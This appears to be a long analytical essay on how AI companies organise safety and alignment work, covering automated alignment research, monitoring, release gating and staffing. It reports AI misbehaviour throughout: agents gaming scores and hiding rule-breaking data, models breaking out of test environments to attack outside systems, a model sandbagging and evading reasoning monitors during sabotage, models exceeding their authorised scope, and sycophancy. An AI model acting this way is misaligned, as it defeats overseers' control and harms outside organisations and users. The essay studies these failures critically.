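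Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

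The conditions favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score or having a chance to improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some attempts will have scored well by luck, and picking the highest score favours those. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better than the volunteers. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to call it a direct comparison, and suggest that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

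Anthropic's own summary reports a larger difference for deception, with the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The paper was originally called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Adding "well-characterized" to the title was sensible, because the agents need a test before they can start.

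Another experiment came closer to commercial training. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent. However, the test covered the same ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

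### Four lines of work and the failures they address

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings because a misaligned model might pass every test of its behaviour. If they could read its reasoning from its activations, they could tell whether it had the right goals or was only acting as if it did. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was still too young for this. In the later AuditBench tests, two of the tools for looking inside a model helped an auditing agent on more than half of the behaviours planted in the models, but none did as well overall as the best tool for prompting the model.

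A different problem arises when a system's work is too good for people to judge. Someone watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder, and so can't reward the brilliant one. This is a harder version of scalable oversight, the problem that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with an office-cleaning robot. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. This helps only if the copies find the flaws and the person can follow the argument.

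Researchers can also use a weak model to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who must supervise a system more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude improve such methods.

Auditors look for faults that nobody has specified in advance. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A person working with an automated agent examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. They caught all three and did not flag the two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained the three saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the task was easier than the one in the 2025 hidden-objective study.

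Monitoring is meant to catch faults that appear while a model is working, regardless of what the audit found. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Chen and colleagues used such a monitor on their own agents and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, which one described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others tried to disguise training data that broke the rules.

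An agent that explains how it is cheating is fairly easy to catch, but Anthropic warns that future models may be less open in their reasoning. Developers could also cause this by training a model to avoid setting off a monitor, since the model may learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

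### Measuring success before the feared event

An alignment team can't count the catastrophes it has prevented. If no AI system escapes human control this year, the team may have done good work, or current systems may have been incapable of escaping. Good test results are also ambiguous, because a model with the intended goals would pass, but so would one that detected the test and behaved well until it ended.

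In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. It admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. This response is reasonable, but it relies on fixing problems after they are observed, an approach that Shah and colleagues reject for the most severe harms.

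Testing one model at a time can also miss faults that appear only when several models work together. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Other faults may show up only after days of work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because researchers can try hundreds of fixes with a half-hour test but only a few with one that takes a week.

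Companies can still make a safety case, but each kind that Shah and colleagues describe has a weakness. A company can argue that its model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought this argument suited the models of early 2025 but might soon stop applying. A company can also argue that it would notice harmful actions in time to stop them, but this fails if the AI systems monitoring the model are also misaligned and don't report what they see. Or it can argue that training rewarded the right behaviour, though it can't easily show that training covered every situation the model will meet. The strongest argument would be that the company understands the model well enough to certify it without testing every input, but Shah and colleagues say researchers are far from being able to make that argument.

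### Product development under another name

Most of the faults that Chen and colleagues' agents worked on are also bad for business, because customers don't want a chatbot that makes things up or leaks their data. In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), Jessica Dai argued that corporate alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". Her main example is training on human ratings, which she compares to a focus group. She thinks it makes a chatbot sound good without changing the underlying capabilities that originally raised concern about extinction.

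Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google, repeat Dai's criticism in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on people's preferences instead, and a product team would also want to know which of two answers people prefer.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, makes the more serious charge that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped build the systems they feared. Training on human feedback had obvious commercial value, since OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times its size. Some researchers joined WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a model browse the internet, because they thought it would make models more honest. According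 to the essay, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, has argued that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, so in his view human feedback was not decisive for ChatGPT.

Research can drift towards the product without anyone acting in bad faith. According to the 2026 forum post *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, work on present products is easier to hire for, gets quick feedback from experiments and makes money, while research on systems far more capable than people has none of these advantages. One commenter replied that the post gave no evidence that current methods would fail on more capable models, and another asked for evidence that they would succeed.

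Companies reply that they need capable models to study. *What just happened?* quotes an early Anthropic paper as saying that researchers once had an excuse for working on theory or narrow systems, because highly capable general-purpose AI did not exist. Large language models removed that excuse. Shah and colleagues add a reason to expect results from current models to apply to later ones. They assume that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, so researchers can use each generation of models to find their mistakes before the next one arrives.

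Commercial models are useful subjects for alignment research because they are among the most capable available and outsiders can test them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Tests on a small model built for research could not have shown how those systems behave.

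This is a good argument for studying capable models, but a weaker one for selling them or racing to build them first, even if sales help pay for the research. The criticism fits the early work on human feedback well but the hidden-objective study badly, since that study trained a chatbot to secretly favor chocolate, which no customer had asked for. A harder test of a company's motives would be whether it adopted a remedy that made its model safer but less useful. Chen and colleagues' study was not set up to find such a remedy, because it rejected any method that significantly reduced the abilities it measured.

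## Where the teams sit and how many people they have

Whether a company makes its model safer but less useful depends partly on who proposes the change and whom they report to. OpenAI's arrangement is unusually easy to follow because journalists saw the memo about its reorganisation of safety staff in the summer of 2026. The table lists teams and reporting lines that companies or outside observers have described, with the date of each description.

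| Company and date | Team or staff | Work | Lead or place in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Safety systems | Included model alignment, scoring rules for training, and tests for dangerous capabilities under its previous head | Saachi Jain (interim), who reports to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Catastrophic risks in each subject | All report to Jain |
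| Anthropic, 2025 | Threat Intelligence | Investigation of sophisticated misuse | Works with the rest of Safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards Research | Research on safeguards | Mrinank Sharma, until he resigned that month |
| Google DeepMind, July 2025 | DeepMind's safety team | Safety of DeepMind's models | Separate from Google's policy team |

The people who enforce usage policies are the hardest to locate within a company. OpenAI moved its "safety teams" in the July memo, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) does not mention the reviewers and investigators who would handle a case like Mark's. They may have moved too, or they may work elsewhere in the company.

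Anthropic's abuse investigators and a research group both belong to the Safeguards side of the company, which also has an alignment team. At Google, DeepMind builds the model and the much larger parent company distributes it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended better coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team. "Policy" could mean Google's dealings with governments rather than its rules for users, but either way the advice implies that the two teams were not working together closely enough. The institute gave xAI more basic advice, which was to do more risk assessment and publish the evaluations it ran.

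### OpenAI's July merger

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists model alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities among Heidecke's duties. He also oversaw rule-based rewards, a safety training method in which developers write rules for what a good answer looks like and software scores the model's answers against them. His job therefore already combined alignment with some of the work of making a model follow a usage policy.

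In early July 2026 Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, according to a memo seen by Wired. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, replaced Heidecke on an interim basis and reported to Glaese.

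Mark Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The first attempt either did not last or did not achieve what Mark Chen wanted.

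The merger could be read as research absorbing safety or, since Glaese's previous post was in alignment, as an alignment researcher taking charge of all the other work called safety. Neither reading shows that one kind of work took resources from the other. Outsiders can learn from a reporting line who makes the decisions, but not how many people or how much computing power each group has.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

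OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in other teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Sam Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

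The timing looked bad because, earlier in July, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Wired reported the merger under Glaese on 10 July, the day before the attack began, so the attack can't explain the merger. The reported end of the Preparedness team came nearly three weeks later.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, had repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment. A spokesperson then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. It gave the same statement to the Indian news site ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies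 Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

Both sides describe senior people who each look after one subject, and neither claims that OpenAI has stopped assessing catastrophic risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. Engadget writes of "staff cuts", but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Her version fits better with what happened to the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, reports that he is staying to work on AI systems that improve themselves. That is one of the three subjects in OpenAI's denial, so he may now be in charge of only one of the team's three subjects.

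Constantin's main objection to the new arrangement is that no single team now considers all the risks together. If the cybersecurity lead decides that a model's skill at breaking into computers is manageable, and the biology lead decides the same about its knowledge of pathogens, someone still has to ask whether the model could break into a laboratory's systems and use what it finds there. OpenAI could say this is Jain's job, since all three leads report to her, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. The head of a dedicated team would have had little else to do.

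Neither kind of safety work appears to have grown at the other's expense that summer. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had also recently left. Their departures are little evidence about budgets, but they show that turnover extended beyond catastrophic-risk work.

### Three ways to arrange the staff

A company can give long-term research to a separate team with its own leader and no product to ship. The researchers can then spend two years on a failure that no current model shows, and no product manager can pull them away to fix next week's launch. They can also report bad news about a model without embarrassing their own manager. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team this way in 2023, but the team never received the resources OpenAI had promised it, according to Fortune (2024). Separation did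 little to solve that problem, because a separate team still depends on others for computing power and access to the newest models. Its work can also end up in a form that product engineers cannot use. And such a team is easier to close, because the company can do so without disturbing its products.

A single safety department puts abuse investigators, capability testers and alignment researchers under one head. This helps with problems that concern all of them, such as a request for help making a pathogen. The head can decide whether to respond with a stricter classifier, more account reviews or a change in training, and can move staff to whichever is weakest. But long-term research tends to be neglected in a department that also handles emergencies. When a state sues over harm to teenagers, somebody has to deal with it that week, while a study of deception in future models can be postponed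 month after month. A head who came up through alignment research might instead neglect moderation, seeing it as routine work.

A shared department can also make it harder for outsiders to follow either kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a new tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads alongside an update on violence prevention and protections for teenagers. Both belong under that heading, but readers can't tell from a steady supply of safety announcements which kind of work is growing.

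The third design puts safety staff inside the groups that train models or build products, which is close to what Mark Chen wanted. Suppose engineers plan to reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. A safety researcher in the group can point out before training starts that the model could earn the reward by deleting the tests. A researcher who sees only the finished model has to discover this behavior and then persuade people to retrain a model they were about to release.

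Embedded researchers usually report to the person who wants to finish on time, which is a problem. Embedding also makes responsibility harder to trace. Anthropic says that safety is part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". That may well be true and may be good practice, but if safety is part of everyone's job, outsiders can't easily tell when a company starts doing less of it.

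None of these designs settles whether the pace of releases is itself the problem, as David Robinson thinks it is at OpenAI. Robinson helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. After leaving, he argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next and cannot take enough care. Mark Chen also sees that releases come faster than they used to, but his answer is to bring safety staff closer to the release so that they can keep up.

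People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" so that one person's mistake does not become a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Redundancy is a good reason to keep some testers separate, even when other safety staff work inside the research groups. Two teams that check the same model independently will sometimes catch each other's mistakes, but a company trying to streamline will be tempted to see the second team as waste.

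The best placement probably depends on the work. Trust and safety staff need to be near the product because they learn about new abuse there and their changes take effect there. Alignment researchers need access to models in training, but also some protection from release deadlines. Capability testers have the strongest case for independence, since they are grading a model that their colleagues want to release.

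### Assessors from outside

Companies have begun to bring in people who work with their internal systems but are employed by other organisations. In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

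Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, found the access much narrower than Altman had promised. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, said it could speak freely only with employees OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached its assessors, they would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

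OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The limits on access to employees matter because employees know things that neither a test of the model nor an organisation chart can reveal. A few candid conversations could probably establish whether the Preparedness team still works as a team, and whether a safety researcher in a product group can object to a launch without damaging their career.

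### Counting the staff

The leading AI companies declined to tell Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many people they employ on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people the firm found might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

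The column also appeared in the Indian newspaper Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which includes the figures. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4 per cent of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, almost a third.

The count covers some trust and safety work, but probably not all of it. Olson's examples of relevant jobs are aligning AI with human values, keeping systems secure, and making sure that chatbots don't send users "spiralling into psychosis". The last is the kind of user protection that OpenAI's distress guidelines are meant to provide. She doesn't say whether Glass.ai counted the people who review flagged accounts, investigate scams or answer appeals. Contractors who do this work for an outside firm would be easy to miss, because their LinkedIn profiles may list that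 firm rather than the AI company.

Glass.ai also raised the number by including some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Few of those participants work full time on one company's safety. The number therefore contains both overcounts and undercounts, and without the list of names nobody can tell which are larger.

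OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. That could be right, especially if many of them work in research teams with ordinary titles. All three companies could easily settle the question by publishing a number and a definition.

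A September 2025 estimate of the whole AI safety field counted about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in related work such as governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical total included 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four companies employed less than 15 per cent of the technical workers, so by this estimate's definition, most technical safety researchers worked outside the companies building the most powerful models.

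Anthropic's figure rose from 40 to 119 in the six months between the two estimates. The company was growing fast, but the figures don't show that its safety staff tripled, because the two estimates used different methods. The 2025 estimate covered dedicated technical teams, with their size judged partly from published research, while Glass.ai counted individuals in a much wider range of jobs. The earlier method misses researchers who publish little and people who spend only half their time on safety. Its list of organisations also includes Apart Research twice. Neither estimate separates trust and safety from alignment, so they can't be used to compare how fast the two have grown.

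The largest social media platforms needed many of their thousands of contractors to judge posts one at a time. AI companies can give part of that job to classifiers and to the model's own refusals, so a smaller staff does not prove neglect. Olson mentions that roughly a dozen of DeepMind's about 4,000 employees did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize. She means that companies get much publicity from small good works, but the example also shows that a small team can achieve a lot. That is more encouraging for research than for reviewing appeals, where twice as many cases need roughly twice as many hours.

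### What companies are hiring for

Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it already employs. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), which Denain and Hutcheson wrote for the research institute Epoch AI, examines the leading AI companies' advertisements as of early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
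| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the sales total), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research of all kinds, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising about 700 jobs, judging by its 21 openings related to its own computer chips, which made up 3 per cent of its listings. Perhaps 50 of the 700 were in research, and only some of those 50 can be alignment jobs. Trust and safety jobs could be listed under several headings, such as engineering or law, so the research figure is little help in estimating their number.

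Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, and that a team with many openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. The rise in sales jobs is natural for a company that is selling fast, but it matters for trust and safety because each new business customer brings users whom the AI company doesn't know. The criminals who used a stolen API key to attack other companies were hiding behind such a customer.

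Safety headcounts can easily leave out the people who label examples and rate answers, although safety training depends on such ratings. xAI advertised 27 openings for work on human data, which includes these tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for labellers, and Denain and Hutcheson think that companies other than xAI tend to outsource the work or recruit for it less visibly.

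### Staff who moved between the two kinds of work

Andrea Vallone worked on model policy at OpenAI, deciding how models should respond to difficult requests, before joining Anthropic's alignment team. The move makes sense because both jobs require specifying good behaviour precisely enough to train a model on it. Someone in model policy does this for what a chatbot should say to a suicidal user, and an alignment researcher does it for honesty or obedience.

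Glaese, the former head of alignment, made a similar move within OpenAI by taking responsibility for its safety teams. Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI was different because he joined a team that already dealt with catastrophic risk. It shows companies competing for the same specialists rather than movement between the two kinds of work.

These are senior people who work on how models behave, so their careers are weak evidence about everyone else in trust and safety. An investigator who can trace a network of scam accounts has no obvious place on an interpretability team, and an interpretability researcher may not know when a threat is serious enough to call the police.

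## How each kind of work can delay or change a release

An abuse investigator and an interpretability researcher might both think a model isn't ready for release, but they would rely on different tests. Companies check a model before launch in at least three ways, and it can do well on two of them and badly on another.

Hacking tests differ by purpose. To test policy compliance, a tester poses as a criminal and asks the model to write an attack, and the model passes if it refuses. To test for dangerous capability, staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses and measure how good its attacks are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that using this version approximates what a determined attacker could get out of the model. To test alignment, staff give the model a legitimate task that it can barely do and watch whether it breaks into a system it has no permission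 to access.

A model that fails the policy test needs more safety training or a stricter classifier. The company uses the capability score to decide how strong the safeguards must be. A high score isn't a fault, since people who defend computer systems also want a skilled model. A model that fails the alignment test may do harm without any malicious user, so banning accounts won't help.

### From finished training to launch

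OpenAI's alignment staff can now object to a model before their colleagues start using it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company runs an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and similar models.

OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for slower tests such as expert red-teaming. A model that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm reaches the "High" threshold and needs adequate safeguards before release. One that could create an unprecedented kind of threat reaches "Critical" and needs them during development as well.

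Staff then write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and what would prevent it. Trust and safety work becomes part of the argument for release at this stage, because OpenAI may argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that its monitors and reviewers catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. One measure it suggests is how quickly its human monitoring teams detect and act on abuse. A long review backlog could therefore delay a dangerous model's release even if the review team didn't object to it.

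At the same time, OpenAI runs the policy tests and has staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI then usually gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with reactions to the existing version.

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can accept risks that remain after the safeguards, and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder to hide an objection. OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, but may leave out sensitive details.

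Anthropic reviews its models together every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft a "Risk Report" and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

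The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally hear of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high threshold. The policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic deals with other harms, such as those to a suicidal teenager, under its usage policy.

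Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for its models. Under the 2025 editions, a model that reached one of these levels could go on general release only after an internal governance body had accepted the safety case. At all three companies, testers can give the company a reason to delay a launch, but they cannot veto it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

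In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. One change rewarded the model in training for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together probably weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

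The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease, and began the rollout on 24 April. Over that weekend, staff saw that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday.

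The testers who had objected were experienced model designers. Abuse investigators had no reason to notice the sycophancy, because nobody was abusing the model. Sycophancy is a standard topic in alignment research, but it got past the tests that could block a launch, which dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Other OpenAI staff were already studying emotional reliance, but their research was not yet part of the launch process.

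OpenAI then changed its rules so that deception, hallucination, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if users seemed happy and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. The new rules give behaviour testers more influence, but executives must still be willing to act on a vague complaint when all the metrics look good.

### The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses

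OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day, but it could not undo the attack on Hugging Face that its agents carried out in July 2026 during an evaluation of their hacking skills. A launch review would not have stopped the attack, because the agents were working in OpenAI's own research environment. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented it, which would mean that the company's experiments had weaker safeguards for outsiders than its products did.

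According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

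The agents acted without authorisation, which is an alignment failure. But the result was a break-in, which security engineers know how to handle. They can isolate networks, remove access and attack their own defences to find gaps, which helps regardless of why the model acted. They can also check that a network connection is cut, but they have no comparable check on a model's goals. OpenAI therefore strengthened security and monitoring first, and required more evidence of good behaviour before it resumed the largest run. It also applied its alignment methods to more stages of training.

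The Preparedness Framework had already linked the two subjects. Hacking was the only skill for which a High rating required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to get past its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomed the attention to misalignment in models used inside the company but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that the safeguards worked.

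OpenAI's new alarm procedure lets staff pause training, a power they don't have over launches. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Astra had no part in the July attack, but OpenAI's capability testers soon had concerns about it too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking skill. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading company to publicly slow a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had reportedly split up its Preparedness team days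 before, and Constantin notes that the company did not disclose who made the August decision.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one evaluation, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still promising a revision. It paused only some of the work on Astra and continued the parts that met its new security rules. OpenAI could reply that it confirmed the rating only once the safeguards were ready, but it decides both when a model is Critical and which safeguards are enough, so the requirement to halt constrains it less than it seems to.

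OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, the version for everyone else refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers, account monitoring and stricter refusals for users it considers risky. Capability testers had raised the concern, and OpenAI responded largely with trust-and-safety tools. These safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate customers' harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

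Astra did well in most alignment tests. In one simulation, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. In another simulation, of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A worse result was that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI published these findings and released the model anyway, pointing out that Astra did these things mainly under instruction and otherwise broke fewer rules than Sol. That defence is reasonable, but good test results are less reassuring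 when a model can hide what it does.

The decision also depended on how OpenAI defines the three provisional tiers for loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws. A model in the second tier can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra "sometimes" evaded detection in the sabotage tests, but neither "reliably" nor "sometimes" is defined numerically.

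Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal alignment tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI had been able to release Astra by limiting who could use its most dangerous skills. The same approach would do little for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do so even when the customer is trustworthy. The public knows much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about Astra, because OpenAI publishes system cards when it launches models.

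The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction.

### Weaker promises to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic had by then loosened their written promises to hold models back. OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its April 2025 framework allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more careful than the rival.

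Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, even if that meant a pause. It now says such a promise faces a collective action problem, because one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

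The revised policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched those competitors. Neither applies in a close race against even one careless company, when commercial pressure to release is probably strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to its executives.

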